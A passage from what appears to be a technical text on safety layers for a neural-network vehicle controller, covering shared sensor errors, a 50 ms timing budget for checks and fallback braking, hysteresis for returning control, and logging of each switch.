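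### When the fallback relies on the same bad estimate

In the earlier case, where the network estimates that an obstacle 30 m away in fog is 40 m away, all four methods use the same wrong distance. The Simplex test passes because 20² = 400 is less than 16 × 40 = 640. A predictive safety filter makes no change, a relaxed problem needs no slack, and the stored plan stops the car at 40 m.

Full braking would still work because it does not use the distance. However, only an independent measurement can trigger it. If a radar measures 31 m with an error of at most 2 m, the obstacle is at least 29 m away. The program can give the layer 29 m instead of 40 m, and the layer then brakes at 6.9 m/s² and stops in time.

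Two sensors can still share a weakness. Fog may affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and two networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake. The tests also share the speed measurement. If the speed sensor reads 18 m/s when the car is travelling at 20, the computed stopping distance is 20.3 m instead of 25 m. With an obstacle 22 m away, the program will wrongly calculate that the car can stop in time, even if the camera and the radar are both correct.

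A designer can look for such weaknesses by listing every input that the layer, the trigger and the fallback use. If all three share an input, the designer should consider what happens when it is wrong, and inject that error in testing.

### The order of checks and the time they need

The program should have a fallback ready before it starts the solver. At the beginning of each period, it loads the first action of the stored fallback as the command to send. It replaces this command only if the layer's answer passes every check. A late or missing answer then needs no special handling, because the fallback is already loaded.

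For a period of 50 milliseconds, a designer might divide the time like this:

| Time after the image | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Load the stored fallback |
| 0–15 ms | Run the network |
| 15–16 ms | Check that the problem data are finite, recent and within range, and compare them with the other sensors |
| 16–36 ms | Run the solver, and stop it at 36 ms |
| 36–38 ms | Check the answer against the original constraints |
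| 38–44 ms | Simulate one period with this answer, then compute and check a fallback from the resulting state |
| 44 ms | Send the new answer if everything passed, or the loaded fallback if not |
| 44–50 ms | Allow for delays on the way to the brakes |

The simulation has to start from the state in which the brakes will respond, not from the state in the image.

The program accepts an answer only after it has found a valid fallback from the next state. If the first period has a valid fallback and the model and estimates are correct, every later period therefore has one too, as in the shifted-plan proof.

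The solver's 20 milliseconds must cover its slowest case, which is easier to establish for EIQP because its iteration count is fixed. Gracia and colleagues give a probabilistic upper limit on their solver's iteration count. The simplest limit of this kind comes from independent trials. After 299 trials, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of future runs in the same conditions will need no more iterations than the highest number observed. That would still allow one overrun in 100 periods, or one every five seconds, so the reserved fallback remains necessary.

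A separate timer should send the loaded command at 44 milliseconds even if the main program has stopped responding. The brake controller also needs its own default in case no command arrives.

The choice of fallback should depend on which check failed:

- If the solver is late or returns NaN but the data look plausible, the program follows the stored plan.
- If the constraints contradict each other and the other sensors confirm the distance, it uses the backup controller, or the relaxed answer if the car can no longer stop in time.
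- If the sensors disagree about the distance, it uses a controller that doesn't depend on the doubtful one.

The estimates of 40 m and 20 m in the example at the start of the section fall under the last case. Without a second sensor, the program has to assume the shorter distance and brake fully, unless a following car makes that more dangerous.

### Returning to the layer

The program should switch to the fallback at once. If it waited for three bad periods while the car coasted towards an obstacle 25 m away, the car would lose 3 m of braking distance and hit the obstacle at 6.9 m/s.

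The program can return to the layer's command more slowly than it switches to full braking. Without a delay, a noisy distance estimate near the threshold could make the car alternate between the two many times a second. The program can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for returning than for switching, held for several periods in a row. For example, it might return only after d has exceeded v²/16 by at least 5 m for ten consecutive periods.

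During full braking, d and v²/16 fall by the same amount, so the margin between them stays constant. If the obstacle is really 26 m away, the margin stays at 1 m and the car brakes to a standstill. If the obstacle is really 40 m away and a single false estimate of 20 m triggered the fallback, the margin is 15 m and the layer takes over again after half a second. By then the car has slowed to 16 m/s with 31 m left, and needs to brake at only 4.1 m/s².

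Before returning, the program should clear any starting point the solver saved from the failed problem, since a stored NaN could make the next solve fail too. It should also limit how often it returns. For instance, after three switches within a minute, the car could stop and wait until the responsible person has found the cause.

That person needs a record of each switch. The program should save the image, the other sensor readings, the problem data, the solver's status, the violations and the time taken by each step. It should also save which check failed, which fallback it used and when the layer took over again. FORTRESS records which danger ruled out each landing place, which helps to explain why it chose another. The program can write these records after it has sent the command, so that logging never delays the brakes.
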